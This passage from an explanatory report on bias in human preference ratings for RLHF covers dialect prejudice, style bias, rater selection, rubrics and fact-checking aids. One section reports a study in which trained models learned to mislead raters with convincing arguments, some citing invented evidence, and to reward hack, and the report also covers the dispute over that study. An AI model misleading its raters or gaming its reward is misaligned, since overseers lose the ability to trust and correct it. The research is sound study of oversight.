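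The adjectives the models tied most strongly to African American English included "dirty", "lazy" and "ignorant". When the researchers named African Americans openly, the top five adjectives from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all favourable, such as "brilliant" and "passionate". The hidden associations also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

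The researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without human feedback, to see what the feedback had contributed. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open associations rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The favourability of the hidden associations did not change significantly, going from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.

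In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's preference data with three methods, then repeated one of the methods on another base model, Mistral. They measured the hidden associations before and after training.

The two base models started with different patterns. Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English, and neutral ones to standard English. Preference training strengthened or weakened some associations but left each model's overall pattern largely intact. Training for longer or on other preference data made little difference, and neither did translating about 75,000 of Anthropic's examples into African American English. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3, which had much more training, came closer to treating traits alike, but it linked most of them to standard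 English.

Barnhart and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, and none of their preference data targeted prejudice against a dialect. Their results therefore show that ordinary preference training doesn't remove the prejudice as a side effect, but they leave open whether other training could.

They also suggest that raters are not its main source, since the model had these associations before it was trained on any rater's choices. Two papers from 2026 find that the problem persists in newer models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* reports that a model gave the lowest sophistication score to tweets in the dialect 2,576 more times than to tweets in standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, six models all assigned a higher probability to a standard continuation, even after text in the dialect. But when asked to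 choose between continuations, one of them, Gemma-3, picked the dialect 63.4% of the time. Better rater protocols may stop feedback from adding to this prejudice, but they are unlikely to remove it.

### Did training teach a model to mislead its raters?

The experiments described so far examine either the reward model or what a trained model associates with a dialect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people find a trained model's errors harder to detect. Their paper is the most direct evidence that training can exploit raters' weaknesses, though other researchers have disputed it.

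In the reading task, a model saw a question about a long story and two possible answers, then had to pick one and argue for it. The researchers trained it with two alternative reward models, one built from people's judgments of such arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a model wrote a solution to a problem and earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This reward stood in for the judgment of human raters, who in a pilot study had mostly tried a few simple tests of their own.

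People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers could consult the story and had three minutes per question. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers on problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
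|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

False approvals rose by about 24 percentage points on reading and 18 on programming, while the models became hardly any more accurate. The judges used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

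Training made the models better at passing a quick check, and sounding educated was at most one of the ways they did so. The reading model's arguments became more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it invented. The programs became less polished and harder to read, but they passed the simple tests that judges wrote.

The critics found in the code that the reading model was given only the first few hundred words of each story. By GPT-4o's estimate, this left out the information needed to answer in 86% to 89% of cases. The reward models were trained without the stories, on only the question, the two answers and the argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. The paper mentioned none of this, and the critics argued that a developer would treat such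 flaws as bugs, so the experiment didn't represent standard practice.

They fixed one of the three settings, the reading task whose reward came from Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from about 50% to more than 70%, and the reward rose too. In the original setting, the reward had risen while accuracy fell slightly, a pattern known as reward hacking.

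In a further run, the critics kept the new model and prompts but cut and withheld the stories again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it can't be the whole reason for the reward hacking, which also depended on the older model or its prompts.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that human judges with little time can't check a long article either, and that earlier research had also used judges who couldn't see the text. They had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, so they still describe the deception as unintended. They added that cutting long texts is common in widely used training software, but accepted that the largest laboratories may be able to avoid it. The critics noted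 that the judges in the earlier research had other help, such as quotations checked against the story.

The critics' evidence is incomplete. They didn't rerun the programming or reading task with the other reward model, and they didn't repeat the human study in any setting. The missing human study matters because a model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more convincing. In the repaired setting, the model was wrong less often, but nobody has measured how many of its wrong answers people would approve.

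When a reward can't reflect the facts, training can produce errors that people are much more likely to accept. This finding is narrower than the claim in the paper's title. The rates in the table shouldn't be applied to a developer whose reward model sees the source text. They are more relevant to a programme whose raters judge a long document without time to read it. A reward model trained on those raters' choices may learn to score how well an argument reads, even when the model has the whole document. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to repeat the human study with the repaired model's wrong answers.

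## Choosing raters, wording the question and laying out the answers

Corrections during training can only work on choices raters have already made. A programme can also collect better choices by hiring different raters, briefing them differently, changing the question or changing what appears on the screen. These changes need no new tools, but researchers have measured the effect of very few of them on style bias, and some may replace one bias with another.

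### Experts and crowd workers

Subject experts should notice errors that other raters miss, so fewer of their choices should depend on style. But they may still like formal prose as much as other raters do. In Findeis and colleagues' audit, the experts who voted on MultiPref favoured formal answers almost as strongly as the non-experts did.

MultiPref is suited to comparing crowd workers with experts because two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs.

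Not all of that is due to expertise. Jha ran the same comparison on MT-Bench, a smaller dataset in which the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts had judged the same answers. Both groups knew the material, but they still chose opposite winners in 8.5% of comparable cases. Across all of MultiPref, the two experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, counting a tie as a verdict. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) excluded pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference, and still found disagreement about the winner in about 39% of the dataset.

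*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar result from a smaller test. It compared highly educated in-house annotators, who had gone through several rounds of training, with external annotators on 209 pairs. Leaving ties aside, the two groups gave opposite verdicts 6.5% of the time.

None of these comparisons includes gold labels, so they can't show which group was right. AI judges can't settle it either. The three that Jha tested agreed with the crowd's majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts', but in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, AI annotators agreed more often with the trained in-house group. That second sample was weighted towards pairs where the two groups had disagreed.

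How much the choice between expert and crowd raters matters depends on how the programme uses the votes. Both groups' votes ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, because most reversals on individual pairs cancelled out in the averages. But Jha estimates that the order of ten models would change 86% of the time, because their scores would be closer together. A reward model learns from each pair, so its training data includes every reversal.

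Hiring experts may not produce a single right answer to questions of value. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* found that mental health experts disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and argued that averaging their scores can't resolve the disagreement. Whether a reply to a distressed user should be warm or brisk is partly a question of value, unlike whether it gives the right dose of a drug.

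Experts also cost much more. A study of lawyers, described below, valued most of their time at $125 an hour, or about $4 for a typical comparison, while Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers 60 pence per pair. It therefore makes sense to send experts the pairs in which the two answers make conflicting factual claims, and the rest to other raters. Experts are also poor judges of how a text reads to a beginner, since they find their own jargon easy.

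### Raters who share the users' dialect

Speakers of a dialect can tell whether a model's reply in it sounds natural or like a parody. Other raters can only guess, and may attribute their unease to the answer's quality. If 2% of a programme's raters speak Scots and it assigns pairs at random, about 98% of the votes on a Scots reply will come from people who don't speak it.

Sending those pairs to Scots speakers should improve judgments of whether the language is right, but it may not raise the replies' scores. Lambert's French-speaking students favoured the English guises, and the speakers of African American English in Basoah and colleagues' experiment preferred an agent that used standard English. So a programme should ask these raters separately whether the facts are right, whether the dialect is natural, and whether they would want a reply in it. A single vote for the standard version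 would not show that a rater found the dialect reply accurate and natural but did not want a reply in dialect.

The main drawback is that few suitable raters may be available, so each has to judge many pairs. If five people judge 200 pairs each and two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.02, their 1,000 ratings carry only as much information as about 200 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for repeated judgments. Recruiting a sixth speaker would add more information than collecting another 200 ratings from the first five.

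### Raters who know how models write

People who have read a lot of model prose may be less impressed by it, because they have learned that it can be smooth and still wrong. There is good evidence that they recognise it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked nine people to sort magazine and newspaper articles into human and machine writing. The five who often used language models for writing tasks caught 92.7% of the articles that GPT-4o had written. The other four caught 56.7%, but also labelled about half of the human articles as machine-written, so they were close to guessing.

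Nine people is a tiny sample, but the way the researchers found them makes the result more credible. One frequent user did almost perfectly in a first trial, so they recruited four more with a similar background, and all four did about as well. The occasional users took any fancy word as a sign of a machine, while the frequent users knew which particular words models overuse.

This test measured detection, and raters who recognise a style may still be influenced by it. In most programmes a model wrote both answers, so recognition alone gives no reason to prefer either. A rater who dislikes machine prose might mark down whichever answer has more of it, as some of Juzek and Ward's participants seem to have done with "delve". That would replace a bias towards polish with a bias against it, and raters could prefer an inaccurate answer because it sounds casual.

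Raters' familiarity with model writing also goes out of date. When Russell and colleagues switched to articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, then a new model, one of the five frequent users caught only 5 of 30 because that rater relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Screening for experience is cheap, since the researchers did it with a short survey and paid $2 per article. But a programme should run the matched test on experienced and inexperienced raters before it pays more for the experienced ones.

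### What to tell raters about truth and style

OpenAI published the instructions it gave raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters were to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and being helpful included writing clearly and not rambling. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluation. Even then, they could choose a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful if the stakes were low.

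The evaluation rule is better than just asking raters which answer is "better", because they can use it to decide when truth and helpfulness conflict. Raters must still judge what counts as "slightly less truthful". A programme can set more specific rules for the errors it considers important. For the Everest question, the rule might be to reject any answer that is off by more than five degrees, however well it reads.

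A general warning about style looks less promising than a rule about errors. The Duke team warned mock jurors only that manner can affect belief, and the warnings did not significantly reduce the effect of a hesitant manner. A rule about errors gives raters something to do, though it can't help them see errors they would otherwise miss. The programme can use the matched test to compare the two kinds of instruction if it assigns raters to them at random. This needs at least twice as many ratings as a single test, because the programme has to estimate the effect of style under each instruction.

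### What raters expect of the model

Raters also get an idea from the briefing, intended or not, of how good the model is. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. A third of them first read an accurate description of their model. Another third read that they were using a better model than they really were, and the rest read that they were using a worse one.

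Before using their model, people in the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 in the undersold group. They then used it to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms, after which the gap was smaller but still there. The quality of what they produced depended on which model they actually had, not on how it had been described. Whether they felt the model had met their expectations predicted how their opinion of it changed, but how well they had done on the tasks did not.

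The study measured impressions of a whole model, not choices between two answers. When a rater compares two unlabelled answers, a high or low expectation applies equally to both and can't favour either. The finding therefore mainly supports hiding model names, which takes no extra work. Hiding names works less well if raters can recognise a model from its writing, so the frequent users who might resist polish are also the hardest to keep from knowing which model they are rating.

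Expectations could still change how carefully raters check. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's beliefs about a self-driving car changed the driving they preferred. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All of them then compared pairs of videos, each with one faster drive and one more cautious drive.

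People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen the good driving. The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covered 46 people per group, after the researchers removed many others for failing checks, and used only the answers in which people said they were extremely confident.

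Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits, or showing them samples of its current behaviour. A text-rating programme could open each session with a few of the model's recent answers, both right and wrong, marked with their gold labels. This may help particularly with confident errors, because in the witness experiments people stopped trusting a confident witness once they learned that the witness had been wrong about something else.

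The samples shown to raters in a briefing have to be representative. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish honest calibration from manipulation by whether the examples reflect what the system does. Seeing five confident errors in a row might teach raters to distrust every confident answer, including the correct ones. Nobody has shown that such a briefing improves ratings of text, but it takes only a few minutes per session, so a programme could easily test it.

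### Tired and inconsistent raters

Raters often contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, but with only 75 comparisons in all, the difference may be due to chance. Small differences in style probably affect slight preferences most. If slight preferences also prove less stable, that is a reason to record how strong each preference is.

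Ghafouri and colleagues found that a screening questionnaire would not have kept out unreliable raters in their data on harm, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. Repeating a few pairs later in the work is a more direct check, and it adds about 5% to the cost if one pair in twenty is a repeat. Repeated pairs can't reveal a steady preference for polish, because that preference makes a rater more consistent.

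Fatigue is a plausible cause of both inconsistency and reliance on style, since checking facts takes more effort than noticing a tidy layout. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress could push many raters in the same direction, in which case collecting more votes would not cancel the effect. They offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements. A programme that gives each rater pairs in random order can check whether raters choose the more polished response more often late in a shift.

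### One overall choice or separate scores

When raters choose the better answer overall, each rater decides how much an error should count against good prose. If raters score correctness and style separately, the people running the programme can make that decision instead. In the worked example for the matched test, polishing a wrong answer recovered 40% of what it lost by being wrong. With separate scores, they could set that figure at 5%, or count style only when two answers are equally correct.

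This works only if the two scores are separate. In Hosking and colleagues' study, workers checked for errors using a list of error types, but still missed more when the tone was authoritative. Miletić and Falk got more encouraging results with specialists, who found polished paragraphs clearer but hardly more trustworthy.

Having different people rate style and accuracy removes one source of overlap between the two scores. A rater who has just praised an answer's style may feel some pressure to give it a consistent score for accuracy. Splitting the questions also saves money, because experts can spend all their time on facts while ordinary users, who know best what they find readable, judge the prose.

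But the person checking the facts still reads the prose, as Hosking and colleagues' fact-checkers did, even though a separate group gave the overall scores. So dividing the work is not enough unless the checkers also have a way to verify the facts or the style is hidden from them.

Another argument for keeping one overall choice is that people seem to make it faster and better. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting an email to a client about a merger. For each task, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents at three levels of quality by telling it how deep, precise, complete, clear, decisive and nuanced to be. On some tasks a lawyer compared the documents in pairs, and on others scored each one against a detailed rubric that legal experts had written.

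| Measure | Choice between two | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| How often the better document won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| Cost at $125 an hour | $4.00 | $9.85 |

On these figures, the rubric cost more than twice as much and did little better than chance. One reason is that two documents of different quality got the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the time.

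However, the better documents were usually also longer. Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the worse document in each of 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, then asked lawyers to choose again. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' accuracy above chance was associated with length. If that share holds for the whole dataset, removing it would lower the lawyers' accuracy from 66.9% to about 56%, barely above the rubric's result. The lawyers may have had good reason to prefer longer documents, because a thorough legal analysis takes more words. Length may also have affected the rubric scores. But overall choices could be fast and seem accurate partly because raters use length as a shortcut, even raters like these lawyers, who had between 3 and 35 years of experience.

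The experiment also provides little evidence about factual errors, since the researchers varied depth and precision but did not plant false statements. A rubric may work better when its criteria name specific facts. The criterion "Gives a temperature between 69 and 71 °C" has the same answer whatever the response's register, and a rater needs no expertise to apply it. But someone has to write such a criterion for every question, which is practical for a few hundred test questions but not for the varied requests users send.

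### How a rubric can reward style

A judgment broken into criteria can still be biased, because someone has to choose the criteria and how many points each is worth. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter. Three students of Korean language and literature scored 30 argumentative essays in Korean, six by school pupils and 24 by four language models, on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the pupils' 53.44.

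| Criterion | Models' average lead over pupils (points) |
|---|---|
| Spelling and other written norms | 4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | 2.47 |
| Sentence construction | 2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | 2.06 |
| Eight other criteria together | 8.47 |
| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

Spelling norms and register accounted for 8.19 points, or 44.7%, of the net gap between the models' essays and the pupils'. The models' essays got full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. The pupils did better on creative content and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed much less about those qualities. Because a rubric measures spelling reliably but originality poorly, its designers may be tempted to give more points to whatever readers can agree on.

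The rubric's designers gave half of the points to expression, whereas the national framework they started from gives it 10 points out of 45. If we reduce the whole expression section to that share and scale up the rest to match, the models' total lead stays at about 19 points, but spelling and register then account for less than 4 of them. Anyone who used the original total to measure argument would have been counting correct spelling as good reasoning.

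A school can reasonably award marks for spelling, and the pupils' mistakes were real, but the total is misleading when someone takes it as a measure of something else. The sample was also small, and the readers who scored the essays had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch were by models. They recorded a guess about each essay's source as they scored it, so their scores may partly reflect who they thought had written it.

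A criterion on which every answer gets full marks does no harm when raters compare two models' standard English answers, because it adds the same points to both. But a correct reply in Scots would lose points for spelling and register. Human-written answers would also lose points for typing errors, which distorts any comparison between a model and a person. Before using a rubric, a rating programme can score a few pairs of answers that differ only in style and add up the differences in points.

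### Side by side or one at a time

Seeing two answers together gives a rater information that neither contains by itself. A boiling point of 85 °C looks plausible alone, but if the other answer says 70 °C, the rater knows that at least one is wrong. However, differences in register also stand out more when the answers are side by side.

There is evidence that language models show more dialect bias when they compare texts side by side. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* asked three models to rate tweets in African American English and standard English versions of them for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated the dialect tweets less favourably even when they saw one tweet at a time, and the gap widened when they saw both versions together. The gap did not consistently widen in further tests on other versions of Llama. The experiment involved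 no human raters, and it measured stereotypes about language, not judgments of whether an answer was true.

The closest human evidence, however, suggests that comparing options side by side can reduce bias. Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2015), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, had people act as employers and choose workers for a task. The employers knew how each candidate had done in an earlier round and earned money according to how their chosen candidate did in the next one. Employers who compared two candidates relied more on past performance and less on gender stereotypes than those who considered one candidate at a time.

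A 1996 experiment by the psychologist Christopher Hsee helps to explain why. He asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One looked new and had 10,000 entries, while the other had a torn cover and 20,000 entries. People who saw only one of them offered more for the one that looked new ($24 versus $20), but people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries ($27 versus $19). A torn cover is easy to judge on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without something to compare it with.

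Polish is like the dictionary's cover, since a rater can notice it in a single answer. Whether correctness is like the number of entries depends on what the rater knows. Hsee's participants could see that 20,000 entries is more than 10,000, and Bohnet and colleagues' employers could see who had scored higher. A rater who sees 70 °C beside 85 °C learns that the answers conflict, but not which is right. Seeing the two side by side should help raters who can work that out, but the others will have to choose on some other basis, possibly the difference in style, which is easy to see.

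Seeing two answers together may help raters notice which is more accurate. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected scores for single answers and direct choices between the same answers. The two methods disagreed for 58% of 500 human comparisons. That figure includes cases in which only one method produced a tie, and two raters answering at random would disagree about two-thirds of the time. In the examples the researchers examined, people tended to give higher scores to denser answers when they saw them alone, but to prefer the more accurate answer when they saw two. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than those of current, stronger models.

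In the same study, the researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices between answers and another on its scores for single answers, then used each to pick the best of several answers. When people compared the picks directly with another model's answers, the reward model trained on choices improved on the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people scored answers one at a time, the improvements were 4 and 5 points. A developer who trains and tests with the same layout may therefore overestimate how much the model has improved.

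A programme can find out which layout produces less style bias in its own raters by running the matched test both ways, with half of the raters seeing answers side by side and half seeing them one at a time. The result may well differ by subject. Side-by-side choices seem the safer default where raters know enough to judge between conflicting answers. It would be wise to collect some single ratings for dialect too, because the effect of comparison on people's dialect bias is unknown.

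### Rewriting both answers in a neutral style

If style misleads raters, a programme could have a language model rewrite both answers in the same plain English, with the same layout and about the same length, and ask raters to judge the rewrites. In the Everest example, the formal wrong answer and the plain right one would then differ only in the temperature stated.

A simple program can safely strip headings, bold type and bullet points from the answers without changing the words. The numbered steps of a recipe are an exception, since they help the reader follow it.

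Rewriting the words is riskier. The checkers in Priest's study flagged meaningful changes in between 3.3% and 11.7% of rewrites. At those rates, between 6% and 22% of pairs would contain at least one altered answer. The changes may not be random, either. A model rewriting an answer might correct the boiling point of water on Everest from 85 °C to 70 °C, and raters would then credit the original answer with a fact it never contained. Protecting numbers with placeholders, as Doan and colleagues did, prevents that correction, but the model could still fix a muddled explanation.

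Even a faithful rewrite hides things that raters ought to judge. Raters can't reward a model for admitting doubt if the rewrite removes "probably", and they may still penalise the hedge if the word stays. The rewrite also hides how clear the original was. If two answers contain the same facts but only one presents them in an order that a beginner can follow, the rewriter will fix the other. Plain standard English isn't neutral between dialects either, because it is a prestige variety. Raters who see only a standard English version of a reply in Scots can't judge how good the Scots was.

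For these reasons, the rewritten versions should be used only to judge accuracy. Other raters can judge the originals for clarity, tone and dialect. This works well with splitting the questions between groups, because the people checking facts would otherwise still read the original prose. It requires two rewrites per pair and someone to check a sample of them for changed claims.

Neutral rewriting hides style from raters, but the style is still present in the original answers used to train the reward model. If polished answers are more often correct, the reward model could learn to score polish as a sign of accuracy, even though the raters never saw the polish. Training on the rewritten answers would remove the pattern, but the reward model would then have to score text unlike its training data, since the chat model doesn't write in the neutral style. A better remedy is to keep the original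 answers and add pairs in which the polished answer loses, as in the correction for jargon described earlier.

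## Giving raters the means to check an answer

Raters need evidence to check an answer, such as a reference answer, a source passage or a test to run. A neutral rewrite can hide an answer's style, but it doesn't help a rater decide whether water on Everest boils at 70 °C or 85 °C. A developer can also have a language model check the answer and report to the rater, but the rater may trust a fluent report as readily as a fluent answer.

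### When an explanation is convincingly wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared source passages with model explanations as aids for checking claims. The study used 200 claims, half of them true, that people had written from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers. Eighty crowd workers, 16 in each of five groups, judged 20 claims each. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by a search program; the third, ChatGPT's verdict and explanation based on those paragraphs; the fourth, both the paragraphs and ChatGPT's response; and the fifth, two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

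The passages raised accuracy from 59% to 73%, and the single explanation raised it to 74%. Workers needed 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and 1.0 with the explanation, so the explanation looks more efficient. The next table splits the claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict, which it did 78% of the time.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
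|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, workers who read it did worse than workers with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, and many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. A majority vote is a poor remedy because everyone who reads the same wrong explanation is pushed toward the same error. Adding the passages raised the time per claim to 2.7 minutes and did not clearly solve the problem.

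For almost a fifth of the claims, the ten paragraphs the search returned lacked some of the necessary evidence, and accuracy was lower on those claims.

### Quoted evidence without a verdict

ChatGPT's 2023 error rate is out of date, but a later trial at Google DeepMind found the same kind of over-reliance. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. On 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, it matched the gold label 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the workers. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

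The researchers then tested which parts of the fact-checker's output helped people with the hard sentences. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts or none. Accuracy without help was 69.3%. Only showing search results and quoted evidence, without the model's reasoning or verdict, improved it significantly, to 73.3%.

Showing raters quotations without the fact-checker's verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% unassisted). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% when the fact-checker was right but significantly lowered it when the fact-checker was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled. Search results without selected quotations made no measurable difference.

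Checking is slow even with help. Participants in these ten groups rated about 14 sentences an hour, so a 20-sentence answer would take them well over an hour.

The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, the pool's unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer helped measurably with the hard sentences, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy. The trial's best result, 91.3% accuracy, came from combining the AI's ratings with those of people who saw quoted evidence. That was two points higher than with unassisted people, but some of the assisted people had practised in earlier rounds, so part of the gain may be due to practice rather than the evidence.

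Raters should see the source passage itself, because a reference they can't open makes an answer look scholarly without helping them check it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* reports that superficial features, such as the year of a cited work, can sway AI judges, and it recommends giving these judges access to the cited documents.

### Twenty minutes of searching

Some programmes let raters look things up. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large preference-data project, worked from a guideline that covers web search and the use of language models. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how much searching helps, giving participants far more time than most raters get.

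In one study, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They recorded a first guess, then read GPT-4's answer and argument, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and were paid $17.50 a question. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4 to help people check its answer.

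Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so the research left people no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. It also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

Confirmation bias is a likely reason, since people who have just read a plausible argument tend to notice what supports it. The first guess evidently didn't prevent this. Researching the question before reading any answer might, but the study did not test that.

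### Reference answers and running code

With a reference answer, the rater only has to decide whether the two answers agree. For the Everest question, a rater can do this in seconds without knowing any physics. The best evidence here for using reference answers is about how often raters agree with each other, not how accurate they are. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors comparing reviews of faulty programs agreed with each other more often when they had a description of a known bug. The method fails when the reference is wrong, or so narrow that raters reject a correct answer for using a different approach. Someone also has to write the reference first, so the method suits test questions better than users' everyday requests.

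A programmer can check code by running it, but this catches only the errors that the tests expose. All the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run the programs, but their simple tests missed many of the errors. With no comparison group, the experiment can't show how much running the code helped. A feedback programme would do better to supply a demanding set of tests than to leave raters to write their own.

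### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Average accuracy is a misleading measure of these aids. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything is also right 90% of the time but never catches an error. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose measuring error verifiability, which is how well a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater who accepts everything can't do well on this measure.

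A rater first judges each answer without its justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: right answers that the rater accepted, right answers the rater rejected, wrong answers the rater rejected, and wrong answers the rater accepted. A rater then judges them with the justification. If a₁ to a₄ are the shares judged correctly in the four groups this time, then

v_bal = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

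The rater who accepts every answer scores 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong answers, so v_bal is 0.5, the same as for guessing. A perfect score is 1.

Their human study used 40 competition mathematics questions and 19 undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight with it. They had up to four minutes for each answer and no scratch paper or calculator. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. That gap could easily be chance, with only about 150 judgments of each kind, but there is no sign that the justifications helped. These students could often work out the answer themselves. Raters who couldn't might gain more from a justification, or be misled more often.

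For larger tests, the researchers used three language models as raters, whose verdicts agreed moderately well with the students'. The researchers rewrote justifications in a more professional style, in numbered steps or in simpler words. None of these changes improved v_bal consistently, and using simpler words lowered it on all the easier mathematics tests. Making the least certain answers sound unsure barely helped, because the answering models' certainty was often a poor guide to whether they were right.

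Preference training seemed to make errors harder to spot. One model's most deceptive wrong answers were those the AI raters had accepted when shown no justification. On easy mathematics problems, the raters caught 72% of these before direct preference optimisation and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect that more fluent justifications removed cues that had revealed errors.

### Checking claim by claim

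Adding information worked better than changing the style. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with several alternatives and marked where they disagreed, which raised v_bal by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues split the justification into individual claims. A much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked each claim as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify, and a rewrite flagged the doubtful ones. This raised v_bal by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models tested, on two sets of questions.

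Jain and colleagues found that verdicts on claims can mislead people. Their result probably differs from Zhu and colleagues' because the checkers differed. Claude was checking the work of small models, while the Google fact-checker gave verdicts on sentences where it was right only 60% of the time. The AI raters in Zhu and colleagues' test may also have weighed the flags differently from people. Showing verdicts makes sense when the checker is much more reliable than the raters, and otherwise quotations are safer.

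Checking an answer claim by claim misses omissions. A checker may pass "100 °C" as an answer to the cook in La Paz because the missing qualification about altitude isn't on the list of claims. A rater therefore also needs to ask what the answer should have mentioned.

### Critiques written by models

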